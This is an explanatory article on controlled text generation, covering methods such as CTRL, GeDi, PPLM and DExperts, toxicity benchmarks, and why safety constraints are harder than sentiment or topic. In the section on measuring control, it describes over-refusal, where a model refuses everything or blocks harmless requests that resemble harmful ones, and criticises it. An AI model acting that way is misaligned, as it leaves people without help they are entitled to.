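# Controlled text generation for safety: why constraints on unsafe content are harder than constraints on sentiment or topic

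## Controlling what a language model writes, and why safety differs

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model's output meet a stated condition while the text stays fluent and relevant. The condition may be a positive tone, a given topic, a particular speaker's style or a required word. Gârbacea and Mei noted in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (2022) that researchers often use "controlled", "controllable" and "constrained" text generation interchangeably. Safety can also be stated as a condition, that the output should not hurt anyone. Whether it behaves like the other conditions depends on how control works and on what it takes to check that a text meets its condition.

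### From next-token probabilities to a controlled text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The potato is", the token "a" gets a high probability, "purple" a low one and "of" almost none. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text x:

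p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. A program picks one token, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. It can always pick the most likely token, sample from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities, or sample only from the few most likely. None of these methods involves a plan for the finished text. The probabilities come from the training data, so anything common there, including insults and bad advice, can appear in the output.

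Control adds a condition, a, and changes the goal. The program should now draw from p(x | a), the distribution of texts that have the attribute a. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, start from this relation:

p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) × p(x)

Here p(x) is the language model's probability for the text, and p(a | x) is the probability that the text has the attribute a. A good controlled text needs both to be reasonably high.

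For example, suppose the condition is positive sentiment, and a language model gives "The potato was delicious" and "The potato was rotten" the same probability, 0.002. If a sentiment classifier gives the first sentence a 0.95 chance of being positive and the second 0.05, the controlled distribution makes the first nineteen times as likely as the second. A string such as "potato joy joy wonderful joy" may get 0.99 from the classifier, so it would score higher than both sentences if the product left out p(x). With p(x) included, the string practically never appears, because the language model gives it a probability very close to zero.

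Controlled generation is simple to define but hard to compute. There are too many possible texts to list and weigh each one. Decoding also fixes each token before the rest of the text is written, although the attribute usually depends on the whole text. For example, a review can turn negative in its last sentence. Control methods differ mainly in how they handle these problems.

### What control looks like

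Dathathri and colleagues gave the model GPT-2 the opening words "The potato". Without any control, it wrote about cauliflower and garlic mash. When they set the sentiment to negative, it wrote that the potato "is a pretty bad idea" and can even kill you. When they set it to positive, it wrote a cheerful post about a family recipe for potato chips. When they set the topic to science, it wrote about nutrition and researchers at Johns Hopkins University.

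Persona control fixes who seems to be speaking, which matters most in dialogue. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that receives "The weather is good today" and the statement "I am a zookeeper", and should continue "Let's go to the zoo!" The paper classifies this example under theme, but a speaker's occupation is also part of a persona. Keyword control requires particular words. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) includes the word set "Bible", "church", "priest" and "saint". A sentence in which a priest carries a Bible into the church of a saint would meet this constraint.

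These conditions are the easy cases, and control over them is still inconsistent. Lorandi and Belz tested twelve systems with the same prompts and measures, and most scored worse than their developers had reported. Success at making text positive or negative as requested ranged from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 93 per cent. A system built for keyword control included every keyword every time. Given only a plain instruction, Llama 2, a general chat model, included at least one of the four keywords in 90 per cent of texts but all four in just 28 per cent.

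Most of those systems date from 2023 or earlier. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones by asking for a style at five levels of strength. A stronger model then judged whether the outputs followed the requested order, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect ordering. Even two harmless style conditions can interfere with each other. For humour in written arguments, the correlation for Google's Gemma 3 fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when the prompt also fixed a level of persuasiveness. For Llama 3.2, writing stories, it fell from 0.81 to 0.36. These are mid-sized models, so the larger drop may not carry over to the strongest ones.

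### Three kinds of constraint

The formula for p(x | a) requires a value for p(a | x), which must come from outside the formula. The source of that value differs greatly between constraints.

To control sentiment, people label some texts as positive or negative, a classifier learns from the labels, and its output serves as p(a | x), the score to raise. This score moves by degrees. In an example from *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), a notice for a campus sustainability day becomes more enthusiastic as a setting goes up, and the first change is little more than an exclamation mark in place of a full stop. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, describe this sort of control as the reverse of a text-understanding task such as classifying emotion or topic. This view is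 useful because it makes plain that the method depends on a classifier that can recognise the attribute and so guide the decoder.

A few lines of code can check whether a text contains a required keyword, so p(a | x) is either 1 or 0. Gârbacea and Mei call generation under such a yes-or-no test hard-constrained, and generation that only has to come close in meaning soft-constrained. Someone still has to decide details such as whether "churches" counts as "church", but after that the result isn't open to dispute.

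Judging whether advice will hurt the reader requires knowledge of the world. Mei, Kabir and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems*, give the example "pour water on a grease fire". They call such text covertly unsafe because it would cause physical harm if someone followed it but contains no openly violent language. "Pour water on a campfire" differs by only a word or so and is sound advice, and no list of forbidden words or measure of tone separates the two. The first is dangerous because water sinks under burning oil, flashes into steam and throws the oil about. To estimate p(a | x) here, a system needs that fact or a proxy for it.

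In the grease fire example, a system that lacks the relevant fact cannot apply the safety constraint, so control depends on knowledge. Liang and colleagues take the usual view that control is separate from a model's knowledge and concerns how a text conveys information more than the information itself. They remark that sentiment control does not require a model to put factual accuracy first, which seems right. They also list safety among the things to be controlled, but their opening example is an insult about somebody's child, where, unlike with the grease fire, the harm is visible in the words.

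Much safety work concerns visible harm, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb, which the system must recognise and refuse. Avoiding advice that only a cook, a chemist or a pharmacist would know to be dangerous is a different problem, because the request may be entirely innocent and the answer may sound helpful. A system can therefore give dangerous cooking advice even if it is good at refusing openly harmful requests.

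People also tolerate less failure in safety than in sentiment or topic. Liang and colleagues class all three as soft control, and Gârbacea and Mei likewise group the removal of toxicity with sentiment and topic. This grouping is reasonable as a description of how one obtains the score. But safety tends to combine the vague boundary of a soft constraint with the strict requirement of a hard one. A program that writes positive reviews 95 per cent of the time is decent, but nobody should use a first-aid assistant whose advice is safe only that often.

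### How researchers measure control

The obvious measure of control is the share of outputs that have the intended attribute, according to a classifier or human judges. The result depends on the judge. When Lorandi and Belz scored GeDi, a sentiment-control system, with three classifiers, it got 95, 98 and 81 per cent. The result also depends on how successes are counted. For another system, which had to control both sentiment and topic, the two success rates averaged 75 per cent, but only 54 per cent of texts got both right. The stricter count is the relevant one for safety, because a text that avoids hate speech but states a lethal dose is still unsafe.

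Fluency is the second measure. Human judges can rate it, or a language model can estimate it through perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/n) × log p(x)), for a text of n tokens

A lower score is better, though good but unusual text scores badly. Researchers need the measure because steering a model strongly towards an attribute tends to damage the writing. In one experiment by Dathathri and colleagues, steering raised the share of texts with the intended sentiment from 19 to 40 per cent, but human ratings of fluency fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5. When they drew several steered samples and kept the best, they recovered much of the lost fluency and raised the share with the intended sentiment to 74 per cent.

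Usefulness on unrelated tasks is easier to overlook. Lorandi and Belz measured success, fluency and diversity of wording, but not whether a controlled model could still do other tasks. That is reasonable for systems that only continue a prompt in a given tone, but an assistant that has been made safer must still do arithmetic, summarise letters and explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife.

This measure is hard to do without in safety work, because a model can satisfy a safety constraint by refusing to answer. Liang and colleagues consider the reply "I can't answer," which is fluent and harmless, but they fault it for offering nothing constructive. A model that gave this reply to every message would have a perfect safety record. A milder and more common form of this failure is over-refusal, in which a system declines or blocks harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Sentiment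 control has no real counterpart to this problem, because refusing to answer does not produce text with the required sentiment.

### Two meanings of "domain"

Much of the argument about whether control methods carry over to safety depends on what "domain" means. People use the word for a subject, such as kitchens, medicine or finance, and also for a kind of harm, such as hate, fraud or weapons. A safety taxonomy is a list of kinds of harm, each called a hazard category.

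One subject can include several hazard categories, and one kind of harm can arise in many subjects. A medical text can recommend a dangerous dose, disclose a patient's records or insult people with a disability, while advice about cooking, cleaning products, electricity or exercise can lead to physical injury. Researchers can therefore test whether a safety method generalises to new subjects or to new kinds of harm. Testing a detector on dangerous medical advice after training it on dangerous kitchen advice changes the subject but keeps the harm the same. Testing a detector on fraud after training it on hate speech changes the harm, perhaps within a familiar subject. Passing one test is weak evidence about the other, and the two are easy to confuse when both are called transfer across domains.

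Sentiment control works fairly well across different subjects. Dathathri and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on film reviews and then used it to steer texts that began "The painting", "The potato" and "The country". It still worked, which they took as evidence that the method is general. This is probably because praise and complaint use much the same words on any subject. "Delicious" is for food, but "wonderful" and "terrible" can describe anything. Dangerous advice has no such shared vocabulary. The grease-fire sentence is dangerous because of a fact about oil, and knowing that fact doesn't help to identify two medicines that should not be taken together.

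Mei and colleagues argued in 2022 that extending the existing control methods to unsafe text is "not trivial because covertly unsafe text spans many domains". By "domains" they probably meant subject matter, since their examples come from kitchens, chemistry and medicine. The question is whether they were right about the methods of the time, and how far the detectors, written policies, internal steering and decoding methods developed since then have addressed the problem.

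## 2019 to 2021: how control of sentiment, topic and keywords works

Most of the control methods available when Mei and colleagues wrote in 2022 date from 2019 to 2021. Researchers built many of them around GPT-2, which continues text but does not follow instructions, so a user could not get a cheerful continuation just by asking for one. Some methods train a new model, while others adjust an existing model's next-token probabilities, change its internal activations, or search for an output that passes a test.

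### Learning the condition in training

The direct approach is to show the model the condition during training. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, put a label, which they call a control code, in front of each training text. They then trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters to predict the next token in the usual way. Since every prediction can depend on the code c, the model learns

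p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

To get a horror story, a user types the code "Horror" and then the opening words.

Nobody could label 140 gigabytes of text by hand, so Keskar and colleagues based the codes on the source of each text. Wikipedia articles had one code, Amazon reviews had another, and Reddit posts had the name of their forum. A review's star rating was another code, which gave some control over sentiment. The same opening words led to different text under different codes. After "A knife", the horror code produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the reviews code produced a satisfied customer's review saying the knife "does the job well". After "My neighbor is", the relationships code produced a complaint about a jerk, while the legal code produced a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool.

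A code learned this way also reproduces whatever else its training texts have in common. CTRL's sentiment codes come from Amazon reviews, so asking for positive text also means asking for something like a review. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) tested CTRL on openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave an average positivity of 2.86 to texts written under the positive code and 2.90 to those written under the negative code, so the codes gave no control over sentiment. The raters judged about three in ten of the texts to resemble Amazon reviews. CTRL did much better in tests by Dathathri and colleagues, whose raters found the intended sentiment in 77 per cent of its texts. Those tests used very short openings, such as "The potato", which can probably turn into a review more easily than a paragraph from a novel.

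The other drawback is the amount of computation needed. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of specialised hardware, and adding a new code requires further training.

### Correcting the next-token probabilities

The alternative is to leave the language model alone and adjust its output. Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment. Let "prefix" stand for the text so far and a for the attribute that the finished text should have. By the definition of conditional probability,

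p(next token | prefix, a) = p(next token, a | prefix) / p(a | prefix)

The numerator is the probability that this token comes next and that the finished text has the attribute. It splits into two factors:

p(next token, a | prefix) = p(next token | prefix) × p(a | prefix, next token)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the result. This leaves

p(next token | prefix, a) ∝ p(next token | prefix) × p(a | prefix, next token)

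The language model already computes the first factor, but the second has to come from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a finished or partial text has the attribute. Using such a score to change the next-token probabilities is called weighted decoding.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", the condition is positive sentiment, and only three next tokens are possible. The numbers here are invented.

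| Next token | Model's probability | Positive-sentiment score | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| served | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The products add up to 0.46, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability of "cold" falls almost to zero, and that of "superb" nearly doubles. "Served" remains the most likely token because it started with the highest probability and doesn't indicate whether the soup was good or bad.

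The correction is exact if the scores are right. People often want a stronger effect, so Krause and colleagues raise the score to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, the three probabilities become about 0.56, 0.01 and 0.43, and "superb" is now the most likely of the three. The resulting distribution no longer follows Bayes' rule, so Yang and Klein (2021) chose not to raise the score to a power in *FUDGE*.

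Weighted decoding has two practical problems. The score should describe the finished text, which does not exist yet. And a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so running a large classifier on every candidate at every step is extremely slow.

### Predicting how a text will turn out

A crude form of weighted decoding keeps a text on topic by adding a fixed bonus to every word on a list for that topic, without accounting for the text that will follow. When Yang and Klein tried this as a baseline, the output often degenerated into repeating the listed words, and human judges rated its fluency at 2.50 out of 5.

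Yang and Klein's own method, FUDGE, uses a discriminator that estimates from a partial text whether the whole will have the desired attribute, such as formality. To train it, they take a letter labelled as formal, cut it off after the first token, after the second, and so on, and label every fragment "formal". During decoding, the program takes the 200 most likely next tokens, uses the discriminator to score each as an addition to the text so far, multiplies the scores by the language model's probabilities and samples from the result.

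Yang and Klein tested their system, FUDGE, on poetry, where it had to look ahead to place a rhyme at the right syllable. They gave it the first line of a closing couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet. The second line had to keep the metre, with exactly ten syllables, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. After a line that ended in "fear", FUDGE wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Without "pretty", "clear" would have been the eighth syllable instead of the tenth. FUDGE met all the conditions in 44 per cent of couplets, compared with 21 per cent for a version of GPT-2 with extra training for the task and none for GPT-2 alone. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45 per cent of the time, because the automatic checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

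Looking ahead also helps with topics. In a text about space, the system wrote "a mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but the phrase led naturally to "Earth", which was on the list. Human judges found 75 per cent of FUDGE's texts on topic, against 49 per cent for the fixed bonus. Yang and Klein admit that the method cannot guarantee the attribute, since the classifier only estimates it and the program considers at most 200 candidates.

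### Contrasting wanted text with unwanted text

GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, makes it much cheaper to score every token. Its discriminator is itself a small language model, which they trained on film reviews with one code for positive and another for negative, much as in CTRL. A program runs this model twice on the text so far, once under each code. The two runs give every token in the vocabulary a probability p⁺ in a positive review and a probability p⁻ in a negative one. If the text so far favours neither side, Bayes' rule gives

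p(positive | prefix, next token) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

The contrast also deals with the problem that CTRL had on book chapters, because it cancels out what positive and negative reviews share and leaves mainly the sentiment. A model trained on film reviews gives film words such as "cinematic" a high probability under both codes. If that probability is 0.02 under both, the score is 0.5, which is neutral. If "delightful" has a probability of 0.010 under the positive code and 0.001 under the negative one, its score is 0.91.

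Krause and colleagues tested this directly by also letting the small model write by itself. When it did so under the positive code, raters thought that 61 per cent of its texts resembled film reviews. When it guided a larger GPT-2 model, the figure was 2 per cent, and the texts were also slightly more positive. Guidance with GeDi slowed the larger model only modestly, from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token.

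They also found limited transfer to new topics. They trained GeDi on four news topics (world, sports, business and science) and then replaced the topic name with other words. "Climate" and "cars" worked after short, neutral openings, but less well after longer ones. This form of transfer is easy because a topic's name is itself a strong clue to the words that a text about it will contain.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models, an "expert" trained on the wanted kind of text and an "anti-expert" trained on the unwanted kind. Each token's probability changes by the ratio between the two:

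new probability ∝ p(next token | prefix) × (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

α sets the strength of control. A token that is ten times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert is boosted by a factor of 10 if α is 1, and by a factor of almost 1,600 if α is 3.2, the value Liu and colleagues used for sentiment. Because such large factors could make very odd tokens the most likely, the program first discards all tokens that are unlikely under the original model. About 4,000 film reviews were enough to train each of the two models.

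Liu and colleagues compared the methods on openings from web pages. After the neutral openings, GPT-2 wrote positive and negative continuations equally often. After the negative ones, all 25 of its continuations were negative. The table gives the share of positive continuations when the methods aimed for positive sentiment. PPLM is Dathathri and colleagues' method.

| Method | After neutral openings | After negative openings | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
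|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 50% | 0% | 29 |
| PPLM | 53% | 9% | 142 |
| CTRL | 62% | 19% | 44 |
| GeDi | 86% | 27% | 58 |
| DExperts | 94% | 36% | 46 |
| DExperts with only the anti-expert | 61% | 4% | 46 |

These figures may slightly overstate how well DExperts performs, because the classifier that judged the output was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the expert and the anti-expert. But human judges also preferred DExperts, so the ranking is probably right. PPLM's result is far below the 74 per cent that Dathathri and colleagues reported, but they used human judges and kept the best of several samples.

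Even the best method failed almost two-thirds of the time when the opening had the opposite sentiment to the target. This matters for safety because many of the hard cases are prompts that encourage harmful text. The system in the last row uses only the anti-expert, so it steers away from negative text but has no model of positive text to follow. It hardly ever produced positive text after a negative opening.

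### Shifting the activations

PPLM changes the probabilities by altering activations stored inside the model. Activations are long lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token, and it reuses some of those from earlier tokens to predict the next one. PPLM alters these reused activations, which Dathathri and colleagues compare to gradually reinterpreting the past.

The program first runs the model as usual, and an attribute classifier scores the result. It then computes the gradient of that score, meaning the direction in which a small change to the stored activations would raise the score fastest, and moves the activations a little that way. If H stands for the stored activations, ΔH for the accumulated change and g for the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), each step is

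ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

where α sets the size of the step and γ controls how far the program evens out large and small gradients. After three to ten such steps, the model computes new next-token probabilities from the altered activations, and the program samples a token. Then the procedure starts again for the next token, which makes it slow. In the tests by Krause and colleagues, PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token, more than thirty times as long as GeDi.

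Without safeguards, the activations drift to values that get a high classifier score but produce nonsense. To limit this, Dathathri and colleagues add a penalty to each step that grows as the altered probabilities move away from the original ones. They also sample from a weighted geometric mean of the altered and original probabilities, so that a token that was almost impossible before stays unlikely.

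The classifier can be very simple. For sentiment, it is a single layer on top of the model's activations, with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute. For a topic, it is a list of words, and the score is the logarithm of their total probability as the next token. Steering with the list also brings in related words that aren't on it. In a sample about science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any listed word.

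Human judges found 11 per cent of GPT-2's uncontrolled texts on topic, compared with 47 per cent of PPLM's. Dathathri and colleagues also tried generating several texts without changing the activations and keeping the one with the best score. This raised the on-topic share only to 16 per cent, but it raised the share with the intended sentiment from 19 to 42 per cent, about as much as changing the activations did. Selection works only if the model already produces suitable texts fairly often, and GPT-2 often writes a positive or negative sentence by chance but seldom writes about a given topic.

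### Requiring and forbidding words

With keywords, checking is easy and the difficulty is to find a fluent text that passes. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, let the user write the condition as a logical formula. The smallest part of the formula, a literal, states that a word or phrase occurs in the text or that it does not. Literals joined by "or" form a clause, and the text has to satisfy every clause. A recipe might have to meet

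(steak or beef) and (garlic) and (not pork)

Logicians call this conjunctive normal form, and they can rewrite any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" in this way. The program then looks for the text with the highest value of

p(text) − λ × (number of unsatisfied clauses)

where λ is large enough to make a broken clause very costly.

The program cannot examine every possible text, so it uses beam search, which keeps a handful of partial texts, extends each by one token and retains the best. It also tracks whether each clause is satisfied and whether that can still change. The clause requiring "garlic" starts unsatisfied and becomes permanently satisfied once the word appears, while the clause banning "pork" starts satisfied and becomes permanently violated if that word appears. The program discards any partial text with a permanently violated clause. It then groups the rest by which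 clauses they have permanently satisfied and takes the best from each group in turn. Without the groups, texts that had quickly used the easy words would crowd out those that had used a difficult one.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for an everyday sentence containing a given set of words. GPT-2 with extra training for the task included 82 per cent of the required words with ordinary beam search and 98 per cent with NeuroLogic. Without that training, it included 8 per cent with beam search and 96 per cent with NeuroLogic. Ten times as much training data improved ordinary beam search only modestly. Lu and colleagues suspect that a model can fit the data better by picking up its style, without learning to obey the constraint.

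A sentence can include every required word and still make no sense. One older search method, given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", produced "A dog is run over by a ball and bites his mouth." *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by drafting a short continuation for each candidate token. The program then adds a bonus to the token's score, based on how likely a missing word is to appear in that continuation. In the paper's example, the sentence still needs the word "snow". "Summer" is the more likely next word, but "snow" is much more probable in the draft that follows "winter", so the program chooses "winter".

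FUDGE needs a trained predictor to look ahead in this way, while this method uses the language model's own drafts. Lookahead improved the sense of the sentences more than their use of the required words. For GPT-2 without task training, the share of required words included rose only from 96.7 to 97.1 per cent, while the overall human rating rose from 2.50 to 2.70 on a three-point scale. Given "dog", "scrub", "soap" and "water", the earlier version (with task training) described a dog scrubbing its own paws, and the new one described a man scrubbing a dog.

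### Several attributes at once

Bayes' rule extends easily to two attributes, a and b. If they are independent of each other given the text so far, then

p(next token | prefix, a, b) ∝ p(next token | prefix) × p(a | prefix, next token) × p(b | prefix, next token)

Programs usually work with logarithms, so they can combine attributes by adding the scores. Yang and Klein did this for their couplets, with separate discriminators for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. It was reasonable to treat these attributes as independent, since whether a line rhymes has little to do with whether it ends a sentence.

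The assumption of independence is less reasonable for sentiment and topic. Suppose that after a certain token, half of the possible continuations are cheerful, the other half are about business, and none are both. Each discriminator correctly gives the token 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the true probability of a cheerful business text is zero. Using the product can therefore lead the program to choose a token after which it can meet either condition but not both.

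Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain this interference geometrically in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*. They represent sentences as points in a space, where positive sentences form one cloud and business sentences another. In their view, the earlier methods in effect aim at the centre of each cloud, or at a point between the centres when they need both attributes. But the clouds may overlap only at their thin edges, far from that point. Gu and colleagues therefore search for the overlap. They start from a candidate point, find the 200 nearest examples of each attribute, move to their average and repeat. They then use the resulting point to guide a language model.

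Their experiment combined two sentiments, four topics and detoxification, which means reducing insulting, hateful or obscene output. This made eight combinations, and each system wrote 1,400 texts. Automatic classifiers scored each attribute separately, in per cent:

| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 64.7 | 63.5 | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| GeDi | 76.1 | 73.8 | 94.2 | 81.4 |
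| Gu and colleagues | 86.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 87.4 |

The size of the loss depended on which conditions were combined. GeDi scored 75.7 per cent on business both when that was the only condition and when the text also had to be negative and non-toxic. When the text had to be positive and non-toxic, the business score fell to 54.3 per cent, and the score for positive sentiment was only 57.6. Business news is often negative, so positive examples are rare. Gu and colleagues' method still scored 91.7 per cent on business in that case. When they searched with the 5,000 nearest examples instead of 200, which brings the search back to the centres of the clouds, their overall average dropped from 87.4 to 75.5. This drop supports their explanation of the interference.

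The new method did best on sentiment and topic but was worse than GeDi on non-toxicity. Its non-toxicity score was 94.5 per cent for positive texts about sport but only 80.2 per cent for negative ones, presumably because complaints can turn into insults. Gu and colleagues did not choose openings that provoke toxic text, which made the task easier. An average gain of six points is useful in a writing tool, but it would not justify more abuse in a system that is supposed to be safe.

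Many of these methods are no longer needed to control sentiment, topic and style. Users of an instruction-following model write the condition into the prompt instead, as Labroo and colleagues did with their styles in 2026. Their results for humour, and those of Lorandi and Belz for keywords, show that prompting has not eliminated interference and is not always the most reliable method.

### What the methods take for granted

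Krause and colleagues suggested that it may be possible to generate text with any attribute a classifier can recognise accurately. The derivation from Bayes' rule supports this in principle, but all the difficulty then lies in obtaining an accurate classifier. Sentiment, topic and keywords have properties that make such a classifier, or a rule that can replace it, easy to obtain.

Labelled examples of sentiment are easy to find because people who review films and products also rate them. CTRL, GeDi and DExperts all learned sentiment from reviews. First-aid tips have no similar ratings for whether they would injure the reader. For poetry, Yang and Klein wrote a program to check whether couplets followed the rules. PPLM's topic lists and NeuroLogic's formulas need no examples, but someone has to know which words matter.

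The two sets of examples should also differ only in the attribute being controlled. GeDi avoids making its output sound like film reviews because its positive and negative training texts are both film reviews. If it were trained on dangerous advice about kitchens and safe advice about gardens, it would steer the output away from kitchens as well as from danger. Avoiding this requires safe and unsafe examples on the same subject, and dangerous advice occurs in a great many subjects.

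The methods also assume that whether a text has an attribute does not depend on who reads it, since p(a | x) includes the text but not the reader. Sentiment nearly meets this assumption, especially because Liu and colleagues trained only on clearly positive and clearly negative reviews. For toxicity, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the annotators did, and as non-toxic only if none did, which excluded comments that only a minority found toxic. They hoped that later systems would adapt to users' different experiences of language, for example with slurs that a group has reclaimed. Physical safety depends even more on the reader. "Take two aspirin for the headache" is ordinary advice for most adults but dangerous for someone with a bleeding disorder. The formula could include the reader, as p(a | x, reader), but none of these systems takes information about the reader as input.

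Finally, the discriminator has to find evidence of the attribute in the words or in a language model's activations. PPLM was also tested on the couplets and completed none correctly. Yang and Klein found that its classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and they suspect that this information is hard to extract from the activations. When a classifier cannot detect an attribute, its gradient does not point towards that attribute. The advice about the grease fire presents the same difficulty, because the text does not include the fact about burning oil that makes the advice dangerous. A discriminator built from a large language model may have learned that fact in training, so the limit is not in Bayes' rule itself. A rule about words cannot replace the fact, because the clause "not water or not grease" would block the dangerous sentence but also "Never pour water on a grease fire."

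## 2020 to 2021: toxicity as the first safety constraint

Toxicity was the first safety property that researchers could handle much as they handled sentiment, because labelled examples and a good classifier already existed. Websites had been dealing with abusive comments for years. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, based a public competition on about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Researchers later used such comments, with annotators' ratings, to train their own classifiers.

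Jigsaw and another Google team also ran Perspective API, an online service that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Its developers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They calibrated the score as a probability, so 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance that the text is toxic, which is the p(a | x) that control methods need.

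Toxicity is also often visible in single words, and a slur is strong evidence of it. This made toxicity easier to detect than dangerous advice, which can require knowledge of subjects such as oil fires or medicines to recognize. But as a result, classifiers tended to rely too much on individual words.

### Measuring toxic continuations

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They scored sentences from English web pages for toxicity with Perspective API. Because toxic sentences are rare, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were themselves toxic, scoring at least 0.5.

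The model under test generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scores them. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If one continuation scores 0.7 and the other 24 stay below 0.2, the prompt contributes 0.7 to the expected maximum toxicity average and counts as a failure in the probability of toxicity.

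Both measures capture the worst case, which suits safety, but they depend on how many continuations the model generates for each prompt. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48 per cent of the non-toxic prompts. If all those prompts carried the same risk, only about 2.6 per cent of individual continuations would be toxic.

Gehman and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. They trained it further on non-toxic web pages and, separately, used a "non-toxic" control code like those in CTRL. A word filter set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero. They also tested PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to shift the model's activations.

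| Method | Maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| Control code | 0.73 | 0.49 | 84% | 44% |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 81% | 43% |
| Further training | 0.57 | 0.37 | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 49% | 17% |

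The word filter did little to reduce toxicity, so a model can evidently be toxic without using the listed words. PPLM did best, but it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. To save time, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt from PPLM, which probably makes its results look better because fewer attempts give fewer chances of a toxic one. Even so, it produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the toxic prompts.

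*RealToxicityPrompts* also checked Perspective API's scores against the researchers' own judgement. The two agreed on 88 per cent of a sample of web documents but on only 80 per cent of a sample of GPT-2's texts. Perspective API was therefore less reliable on machine-written text, which is what the benchmark uses it to judge. Developers of large models adopted the method anyway. For example, *GLaM* (2021), a report on a large Google model, used the same prompts and scorer.

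### Pushing the score towards zero

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three mitigations, alone and in combination, to see how far they could lower a model's toxicity score and whether people would agree with the score. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained on C4, a large collection of web text.

The first mitigation was to remove toxic documents before training. Of the three thresholds tried on the Perspective score, the strictest, 0.05, left only 22 per cent of the documents. The second was to filter the output. The program generated up to four continuations, scored them with a separate classifier trained on Civil Comments, and kept the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third was PPLM. The table shows the probability of toxicity, again over 25 continuations per prompt.

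| Mitigation | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

By this measure, the problem was almost solved for non-toxic prompts. Welbl and colleagues then asked 49 annotators to rate 300 continuations per system, with at least three people rating each one. High scores had become so rare that they deliberately oversampled high-scoring continuations and corrected for this in the averages.

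The mitigations lowered average toxicity in the annotators' ratings as well as in the automatic score. But when continuations from the strongly detoxified systems still scored above 0.75, the annotators judged most of them harmless. Perspective API gave 0.90 to a description of a beer as "a refreshing brew with a hint of spiciness" and 0.95 to an advertisement for lessons on the double bass and bassoon.

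The rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.49 for the original model and 0.17 for the one with the strictest training filter and the output filter. It returned to 0.49 when PPLM was added, but only three of that system's texts had scores of 0.75 or more, so this figure is weak evidence about high scores. Annotators also disagreed with each other, for instance about sarcasm and rudeness towards Nazis. That probably doesn't explain the drop to 0.17, because their agreement across all the systems was about the same as for the original model.

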